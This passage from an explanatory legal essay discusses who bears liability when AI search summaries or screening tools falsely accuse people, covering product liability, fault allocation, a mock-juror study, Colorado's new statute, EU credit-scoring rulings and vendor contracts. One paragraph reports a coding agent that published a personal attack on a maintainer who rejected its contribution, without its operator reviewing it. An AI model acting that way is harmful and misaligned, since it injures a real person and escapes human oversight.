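US courts have begun to allow product liability claims against chatbot companies. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of a lawsuit proceed against Character Technologies over the suicide of a teenager who had used its chatbot. Bloomberg Government's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) calls it a novel case about what counts as a design defect in a consumer AI product. The judge also declined to dismiss the claims on free-speech grounds, according to Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment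 Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). But US product liability law generally covers injuries and property damage, not lost bookings, so it is of limited help to Reid.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive has the same limitation. It applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026 and makes clear that software, including AI, is a product. It covers:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health
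- damage to property, except property used only for professional purposes
- the loss or corruption of data not used for professional purposes

Damage to reputation isn't on the list, and according to the directive's introductory text, purely economic loss and breaches of privacy don't by themselves trigger liability under it. Only natural persons can claim, so a company like Wolf River can't. These limits don't affect claims under other laws, such as defamation or data protection.

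Psychological injury is a possible exception. Someone who developed a diagnosed depression after an AI system called him a murderer could argue that the directive covers the illness and the earnings he lost because of it. The provider would probably reply that the harm came from information, which the directive doesn't treat as a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice reasoned similarly about an Austrian newspaper that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A reader suffered a toxic reaction, but the court held that bad advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. A court could decide that an AI system is different because its design determines what it writes, but the case would be expensive to bring and its outcome uncertain.

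The European Commission also proposed a directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier to prove, but abandoned it in 2025.

### The case for limiting providers' liability

Providers can fairly say that they don't choose what people ask. The Munich searches already contained the words for a fraud scheme, and Google suggested that Starbuck had obtained the chatbot's supposed confession by manipulating it. A court should be wary of someone who provokes a chatbot into insulting them and then sues. But careful buyers also add "fraud" or "lawsuit" to a company's name when they search for it before placing an order, so a provider should expect such searches.

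Google also says that the overwhelming majority of AI Overviews are accurate, in a statement quoted by ASIS International. The overall accuracy rate is relevant to whether the system is useful and whether the company was careful, but it doesn't help a person the system describes incorrectly. Similarly, a newspaper couldn't defend a false story by pointing out that the rest of the edition was true.

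The providers' best argument against having to pay for every mistake is that they would withhold many harmless answers too. Manic (2026), in *A German Court Made Google Liable For What Its AI Says*, predicts that AI search tools will become cautious and stop naming businesses whose identity is ambiguous. Suppose an answer that names a local firm earns the provider 1 cent, one such answer in 100,000 contains a serious false accusation, and each accusation costs the provider $2,000 on average. The expected cost is 2 cents per answer, so the provider saves money by leaving the firm out, even though 99,999 of the 100,000 answers contain no such accusation.

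Small firms with common names would suffer most, because they are the easiest to confuse and bring in little revenue. Something similar has already happened to people. In late 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT stopped mid-answer whenever it was about to write certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue after ChatGPT falsely described him as a convicted criminal. The block protected him from another false story, but it also affected everyone else called Brian Hood.

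The severity of this risk depends on the rule courts choose. The US Supreme Court has held since 1974 that states may not impose strict liability, meaning liability without fault, for defamatory falsehoods about private people, at least on matters of public concern. American providers therefore face less pressure to avoid names than they would under strict liability, which is the usual starting point in Canada. Obeying an order to stop repeating one false claim, like the Munich injunction, also costs a provider much less than paying for every error.

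Providers can also be cautious about accusations without refusing to name anyone. An AI Overview could give a solar company's address and opening hours but leave out a lawsuit unless a cited page identified that company as the defendant. For a person, the system could require details besides the name, such as an age and a town, before it mentioned a conviction. It would omit some true accusations, but a recruiter or buyer who needed to know about them could still search court records.

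## Dividing responsibility between provider and institution

When an AI provider's system writes a false accusation and an institution acts on it without checking, both contribute to the loss. Anna Reid would have kept her concert if the AI summary had been accurate, or if the theatre's manager had checked her date of birth against the court record. The way the law divides the loss affects how careful the provider and the theatre will be next time, and whether Reid recovers her money.

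### Three views of who should pay

People who think the provider should bear most of the loss point out that it can fix an error for everyone at once. If a summary confuses two people named Anna Reid, every venue that looks up the name may read it, and each would have to find the mistake separately. The provider also receives complaints from everywhere, and it can use software to check accusations against their sources before anyone reads them.

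A large provider can also spread the cost. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) quotes Roger Traynor, a California judge, who argued in a 1944 product liability case that "the risk of injury can be insured by the manufacturer". The paper also compares AI systems with employees. A company normally pays for its employees' mistakes at work, so it arguably shouldn't avoid paying by giving the work to software. But that argument also applies to the theatre if its manager uses an AI summary instead of asking an assistant to look Reid up.

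On the opposite view, the institution should bear most of the loss because it knows what depends on the answer. The provider can't tell whether someone who types in Reid's name wants to hear her music or is about to cancel her concert. The theatre knows, and it can phone her to check. It has to check only one accusation, while the provider has to guard against errors about anyone a user might ask about. The theatre also made the decision and could have decided differently.

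Others would make both the provider and the institution pay, since either could have prevented the loss and a party that is never liable has little reason to take care. This is expensive, because Reid may have to sue two defendants who blame each other, and the court has to assign each a percentage of the fault with little to guide it.

### The least-cost avoider

In 1970, the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed that a loss should fall on the *least-cost avoider*, the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply. That party then has a reason to prevent the harm whenever prevention costs less than the harm itself. The principle works well when only one party can do much about a problem, but both the provider and the institution can reduce wrongful exclusions.

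Suppose a provider's system shows institutions 2,000 damaging accusations in a year. Half are false, and each false one that an institution acts on costs its subject $10,000. The provider could remove 80% of the false ones for $200,000. Institutions could also spend $50 to check each accusation they receive, which would catch 95% of the false ones.

| Who takes precautions | Cost of precautions | False accusations acted on | Losses to subjects | Total cost |
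|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nobody | $0 | 1,000 | $10,000,000 | $10,000,000 |
| Provider only | $200,000 | 200 | $2,000,000 | $2,200,000 |
| Institutions only | $100,000 | 50 | $500,000 | $600,000 |
| Both | $260,000 | 10 | $100,000 | $360,000 |

The institutions are the least-cost avoiders, because their checks cost half as much and catch more. But if they bear all the liability, the provider saves $200,000 by doing nothing, and the total cost is $600,000 instead of $360,000. If the provider bears it all, the institutions have no financial reason to check, and the total is $2.2 million.

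A court could avoid both results by applying the Hand formula to each party separately. Even if the institutions check, the provider would prevent $400,000 in losses and save $40,000 in checks by spending $200,000 to fix its system. Even if the provider fixes its system, the institutions would prevent $1.9 million in losses by spending $60,000 on checks. Either party would therefore be careless if it left the work to the other.

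The answer can change with the numbers, which are invented here. If the provider's fix cost $1 million, it wouldn't be worth the money if every institution checked, but it would prevent $8 million in losses if none did. The experiments on résumé screening suggest that many people follow AI output with little resistance, so a provider that assumes all its readers are careful will probably spend too little.

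### Judging by what the provider disclosed

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, suggests another way to divide fault, based on how much the provider told the reader about the answer's uncertainty and sources. Yao compares someone who follows an AI recommendation to a doctor who relies on a radiologist's reading. The doctor has a duty to question advice that looks wrong, but can't question it properly if the radiologist hides any doubts.

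Yao would therefore require providers to supply *epistemic metadata*, such as the sources of an answer, a confidence estimate, and a warning when the model has little relevant training data. A provider that omits this information and presents a false answer as certain could be liable for negligent misrepresentation. If the provider supplies the information and recommends a check, a reader who skips the check bears more of the fault.

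On Yao's approach, the provider would probably bear most of the blame if the summary about Reid stated flatly that she has a fraud conviction. Suppose instead it says that the court record gives only a name, that the system could not confirm whether this is the same Anna Reid, and that the court office can supply a date of birth. A manager who cancels anyway has ignored a specific and useful warning, so the theatre then bears most of the blame.

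The proposal rewards providers for giving readers information they can use, and a general notice that AI makes mistakes hardly qualifies. It would be less effective when a system doesn't detect its own error. For example, a model that has mixed up two people may report high confidence and cite real pages. Links can also discourage readers from checking, as the judge in Keene's case against Google thought.

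A more serious problem is that Yao's comparison concerns the person who relied on the advice, and Reid didn't rely on any. Yao discusses prescription drugs, where an adequate warning to the doctor can satisfy the manufacturer's duty to warn the patient. If courts treated theatres like doctors, an adequate warning to the theatre could leave Reid with a claim only against the theatre, which may owe her no duty of care. Yao's test is therefore better for deciding how the theatre and the provider should share a loss than for deciding whether Reid can recover it.

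It's also unclear how far the proposal covers AI search. Yao gives a search engine query as an example of using a computer as a pure tool, and the ordinary rules on defective products and warnings apply to such uses. But if a manager reads on a search page that Reid is a fraudster, that statement is much closer to the advice in Yao's other examples than to a list of links.

Yao's proposal on records would help Reid more directly. Whoever controls an AI system's logs would have to preserve them in a form that reveals tampering, and a court could hold missing logs against them. AI summaries change so often that the person described may never see the text that lost them a job, but the provider could have kept a copy.

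Logs matter even more when an AI system publishes an accusation itself. In February 2026 a software maintainer reported that an autonomous coding agent had published a personal attack after the maintainer rejected its contribution. The agent's operator reportedly hadn't read the post before it was published. Yao would ask how much freedom the operator had knowingly given the agent, and whether its developer had let it publish without any review. A recent California law, AB 316, prevents people who develop, modify or use an AI system from relying on its autonomy as a defence in itself.

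### What the victim can collect

Suppose other venues also dropped Reid, bringing her loss to $100,000. She has a valid negligence claim against both the provider and the theatre, and the court finds the provider 60% at fault and the theatre 40%.

If each is liable only for its own share, she collects $60,000 from the provider and $40,000 from the theatre. Under joint and several liability, she can collect the whole $100,000 from either one. When both can pay, she gets $100,000 under either rule.

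The rules give different results if the provider has gone bankrupt, or is a foreign company with no assets a court can seize. Under separate shares, Reid gets only $40,000. Under joint and several liability, the theatre pays her $100,000, two and a half times its share. That would be hard on a small theatre, but under separate shares Reid, who did nothing wrong, bears the $60,000 loss.

The court might also assign 10% of the fault to Reid, perhaps because she had known about the false summary for months without reporting it. If the others' shares shrink in proportion, the provider is 54% at fault and the theatre 36%. Under *comparative negligence*, Reid's damages fall by 10%, her share of the fault. A few US states still apply *contributory negligence*, which defeats her claim if she is at fault at all.

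| Situation | Reid receives under separate shares | Reid receives under joint and several liability |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reid has no fault, and both can pay | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Reid has no fault, but nobody can reach the provider | $40,000 | $100,000 |
| Reid has 10% of the fault, comparative negligence, and both can pay | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| Reid has 10% of the fault, comparative negligence, but nobody can reach the provider | $36,000 | $90,000 |
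| Reid has 10% of the fault, contributory negligence | $0 | $0 |

Some places use rules in between. One rule divides an uncollectable share among everyone else at fault, including the victim, in proportion to their blame. If the provider could not pay, its $54,000 share would be split 36 to 10 between the theatre and Reid, so the theatre would pay about $78,300 in all and Reid would bear the remaining $21,700. Under another rule, only a defendant with more than half of the fault has to cover the other defendants' shares. Reid could then collect $90,000 from the provider if the theatre went bankrupt, but only $36,000 from the theatre if the provider did.

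A few percentage points can therefore cost a victim a great deal, especially points that a jury puts on the victim.

### How mock jurors moved the blame

An AI system isn't a legal person, so a court can't make it pay damages. Nguyen and colleagues tested how people assign blame when they would have liked to blame the AI. They recruited 199 people in the United States through Prolific, an online research platform, and gave each two of four invented cases. The cases were a scam that used a cloned voice to fake a kidnapping, a weight-loss plan that harmed a man with kidney problems, the leak of an unpublished manuscript, and an AI agent's deletion of business files.

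In the first phase of the experiment, participants divided the fault in percentages among the victim, the company running the AI system, the person using it, and the system itself. In the second, they learned that the system couldn't bear legal fault and divided it again among the other three. In the third, they learned rules like those in Reid's example and repeated the task, while a calculator showed what their percentages meant in dollars.

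Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks on both cases, 36% blamed the AI system in at least one. Of the 389 usable judgements, each made by one person about one case, 97 blamed the system. People blamed it more often in the cases where the company running it had helped cause the harm (about 40% of judgements on the leaked manuscript and 37% on the deleted files) than in the others (16% on the kidnapping scam and 10% on the weight-loss plan).

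How much of the AI system's share of the blame moved to the victim or the user depends on how one would have expected it to be redistributed. Three participants first assigned 10% of the blame in the manuscript case to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI system. When they could no longer blame the system, one added its 15% to the company's share. Another raised the other three shares roughly in proportion, to 12% for the victim, 47% for the company and 41% for the user. The third raised the victim's share to 25% and the user's to 45%, and reduced the company's to 30%.

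If the company should absorb all of the system's blame, the second and third participants both shifted some of it elsewhere. By that measure, blame moved to the victim, the user or both in 71 of the 97 records, or 73%. If keeping the three parties' shares in proportion is acceptable, only the third participant shifted blame. By that measure, it happened in 26 of 95 records, or 27%. (The other two records had given the AI system all the blame, so there were no proportions to keep.)

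The 27% is better evidence than the 73% that people treat victims and users more harshly once they can't blame the machine. The 73% depends on the assumption that the company should answer for everything the system did, which the three views of liability disagree about. Victims received more blame in 40 of the 97 records by the broader measure and in 13 of the 95 by the narrower one. Under comparative negligence, the third participant's change would have cost the victim $15,000 on a $100,000 loss.

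Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for anyone who carelessly runs or uses a generative AI system. A victim could then collect full damages from the AI company even if jurors assigned much of the blame to a user with no money. The rule wouldn't help in the 23 records where blame shifted only to the victim. It matters less in screening cases where the user is a large employer that can pay its own share, but it could matter a great deal where the user is a small group with little money, such as a village concert committee.

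One objection is that jurors who know the rule might invent fault to reach a rich company. The third phase is somewhat reassuring, since only 10 of 258 records crossed a threshold after participants learned about a rule that made that threshold matter, compared with 3 of 131 among participants who hadn't learned about one. One participant cut the victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough to save the claim, and gave much the same reasons as before. Together, the rules increased the share of outcomes favourable to the victim by an estimated 3.9 percentage points, with a range of 0.3 to 7.6, so some jurors may well adjust their findings.

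None of the four cases was a screening decision. The victims had played some part in what happened, for example by ignoring emails about backups. Reid had done nothing comparable, so jurors might put less blame on her. Participants answered alone online, without hearing lawyers or discussing the case. All participants learned between the first two phases that the AI system couldn't be at fault, so the study can't separate the effect of that information from that of answering twice.

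### Colorado's statute

Colorado has written relative fault into law, but only for discrimination cases. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) replaces a 2024 AI act that never took effect, and applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It covers AI output that plays more than a trivial part in a decision and affects its outcome, if the decision is about employment, education, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential government services.

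Suppose Maria Lopez applies for a job in Denver, and the employer's AI screening tool gives her a low score because it has attributed the other Maria Lopez's fraud conviction to her. The employer must have told her clearly that it uses such a tool, although a prominent public notice is enough. If it rejects her, it has 30 days to describe the tool's role in plain language and explain her rights. She can then ask for:

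- the name of the tool and its developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used, as far as the developer has told the employer
- instructions for seeing the data and correcting factual errors
- a human review of the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable"

Under the definition of human review, the reviewer must have training and the authority to change the decision, must consider the relevant primary evidence available, and must not default to the system's output. For Lopez, that evidence should include the court record. A reviewer who only looked at the score again wouldn't meet the definition.

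These rights come late, since the employer may have filled the job by the time it contacts Lopez. She can correct the false conviction but not the score, because the statute exempts opinions, predictions and scores. She would have to ask for reconsideration and hope that the employer runs the tool again or ignores its result.

She can't sue the employer for withholding the notice either. Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before taking action, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* puts the maximum penalty at $20,000 per violation. Lopez keeps any claims she has under other laws, and an employer can't defend against those by showing that it complied with this one.

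If the tool discriminates unlawfully, the victim can sue both the employer and the tool's developer under the state's existing discrimination laws. The court must decide each one's share of the fault. The statute doesn't create joint and several liability, but leaves it in place where existing law permits it. Like the theory that Workday acted as employers' agent, this gives applicants a way to hold the developer liable.

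The developer is liable only if the employer used the tool as the developer had intended, advertised, configured or contracted for. If an employer used interview-scheduling software to decide whom to reject, the developer would normally not be liable, which seems fair. It would be much less fair if a developer avoided liability by advertising automatic rejection and then prohibiting it in small print. The statute lists advertising and configuration as well as contracts, so the small print probably wouldn't protect that developer.

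The statute also cancels some *indemnities*, which are promises to cover another party's liability. Neither a developer nor an employer can make the other pay for damages caused by its own acts or omissions in breach of discrimination law. A developer can still rely on an indemnity if the employer used the tool in an unintended way and the developer had supplied the required documentation. The statute also allows both parties to buy insurance.

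Many wrongful exclusions fall outside the statute. It doesn't cover suppliers, concert bookings or shop entry, and Reid's one-night engagement probably wouldn't create the employment relationship it requires. It excludes checks for sanctions, money laundering and fraud prevention. It also excludes a general chatbot if nobody markets or intends it for the decisions the statute covers and its terms of use prohibit them. If a recruiter asks a chatbot about Lopez, Lopez could argue that this exclusion doesn't apply because the recruiter intends to use the answer. The employer could reply that the wording refers to how the provider offers the product. The fault rule applies only to discrimination, and confusing Lopez with a criminal isn't discrimination in itself.

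Zweifel-Keegan (2026) points out in *A view from DC* that the statute has no minimum company size and applies to non-profits. California's new privacy rules on automated decisions, which start on the same day, cover only larger businesses and systems that decide without real human involvement.

Employers still face some uncertainty about the start date and the details. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the 2024 act, and a federal court paused its enforcement in April. The suit could still delay the new law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), though the National Law Review reports that the replacement makes many of xAI's claims moot. The attorney general must adopt detailed rules by 1 January, but had published only drafts by the hearing on 26 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making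 Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked for the US Chamber of Commerce that employers get at least twelve months between the final rules and the duty to comply. The attorney general's office has offered only to focus first on "egregious and intentional violations".

### When a score counts as the decision

In Europe, a company that sells scores can have duties to the people it scores even when its customer makes the final decision. The leading case concerns SCHUFA, Germany's main credit information agency. A bank had refused a loan to a person called OQ in the court papers. SCHUFA told OQ the score and roughly how it calculated such scores, but kept the details secret.

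EU data-protection law generally forbids basing decisions that significantly affect people solely on automated processing, except for some contracts, where a specific law allows it, or with the person's explicit consent. The German credit agency SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and that the bank made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice disagreed in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter, continue or end a contract.

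The Court was worried about a gap in people's protection. The law firm TLT explains that the bank wouldn't have the information needed to explain the score, and SCHUFA, which had it, would have had no duty to provide it. Boardman notes in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the duty now falls on the agency, not just the lender. But the ruling didn't make SCHUFA's scoring unlawful. According to Michalsons, another law firm, the Court sent the case back to a court in Wiesbaden to decide whether a German exception applied.

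The result depended on how the bank behaved. Verfassungsblog (2023) stresses the German court's finding that a poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases". A hiring vendor could therefore escape the rule if employers often departed from its scores. Stating in its contract that scores are only advisory wouldn't help much if customers rejected nearly everyone with a low score. A European applicant would have a stronger argument that the score was the real decision if there were evidence that the vendor's customers follow its scores as closely as people followed the AI in the American résumé experiment.

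It is less clear whether the ruling covers a written claim such as "Anna Reid has a fraud conviction". The Court considered a probability that a credit agency calculated for its customers. A screening vendor that sends such a claim to an employer is in a fairly similar position to the agency, particularly if the employer nearly always rejects flagged applicants. A search engine that shows the same claim to anyone who asks is less able to know what decision will follow, and the Court didn't consider that situation.

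A 2025 judgment about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, another credit agency, deals with what the person being assessed can find out. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes that CK's credit score was good. An Austrian court found, in a final decision, that the agency hadn't given CK "meaningful information about the logic involved". When CK tried to enforce that decision, the enforcement court asked the EU's Court of Justice what the agency had to do in practice.

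The CJEU answered that the agency must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied. According to the passage quoted by the German privacy blog datenschutz notizen, the explanation must be concise and intelligible. Providing a complicated formula wouldn't be enough, but an agency could explain how different personal data would have changed the result. If it claims the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

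This kind of explanation could expose a conflation. If a vendor had to tell Lopez that a fraud conviction lowered her score, and that she would have passed without it, she would know what to dispute. Wolf River Electric couldn't demand such an explanation because it is a company.

### What a contract can and can't shift

An institution that buys scores or reports can settle part of the division in advance. Nguyen and colleagues make a similar point about the companies that build AI models and those that offer them to the public, which can bargain over who pays before anything goes wrong. Four terms are particularly useful to a buyer:

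| Term | A useful version | Its main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy warranty | At least 90% of the vendor's flags are correct for people like the buyer's own applicants | A good average can hide frequent errors about people with common names |
| Audit right | The buyer may trace a sample of flags to official records and see which identifiers matched | It finds errors only after the vendor has sent them |
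| Correction deadline | The vendor marks a disputed item within one working day, resolves it within five, and tells every customer that received it | The subject may already have lost the job |
| Indemnity | The vendor repays what its errors cost the buyer in damages and legal fees | The promise is worth only what the vendor can pay |

A warranty without an audit right is hard to enforce, because the buyer can't tell whether the vendor has kept its promise. A small audit can be enough. Suppose an employer traces 50 randomly chosen flags and finds that 12 are wrong. If 90% of flags were correct, as the vendor promised, the employer would expect about five errors and would see 12 or more only about three times in a thousand. The employer now has good evidence of a breach and knows which 12 people to contact.

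The contract should state what happens after a breach. A right to a partial refund gives a large vendor little reason to improve, so the buyer should also be able to suspend the service and end the contract without a penalty. The buyer will have to promise something in return, such as never rejecting anyone because of a flag alone. A vendor can reasonably refuse to cover a buyer that skipped the checks it had agreed to make.

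Caps often make indemnities much less valuable than they look. Suppose the victim of the $100,000 loss, for which the vendor was 60% at fault, collects all of it from the employer under joint and several liability. If the contract limits the vendor's liability to a year's fees of $5,000 and rules out any other claim between the two companies, the employer bears $95,000 of a loss for which it was 40% at fault. Some standard terms are even worse for the customer, requiring it to indemnify the vendor. In Colorado, such a clause would be void for damages resulting from the vendor's own part in unlawful discrimination, if the employer had used the tool as intended.

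An agreement between the buyer and the vendor can't take away the subject's rights, because the subject never signed it. Reid can still sue a theatre that broke its contract with her, even if a vendor has promised to reimburse the theatre. An employer that has to notify an applicant under the Fair Credit Reporting Act can pay a vendor to send the letters, but it remains responsible if nobody sends them. A theatre that relies on a free search page usually can't negotiate and has to accept the provider's standard terms.
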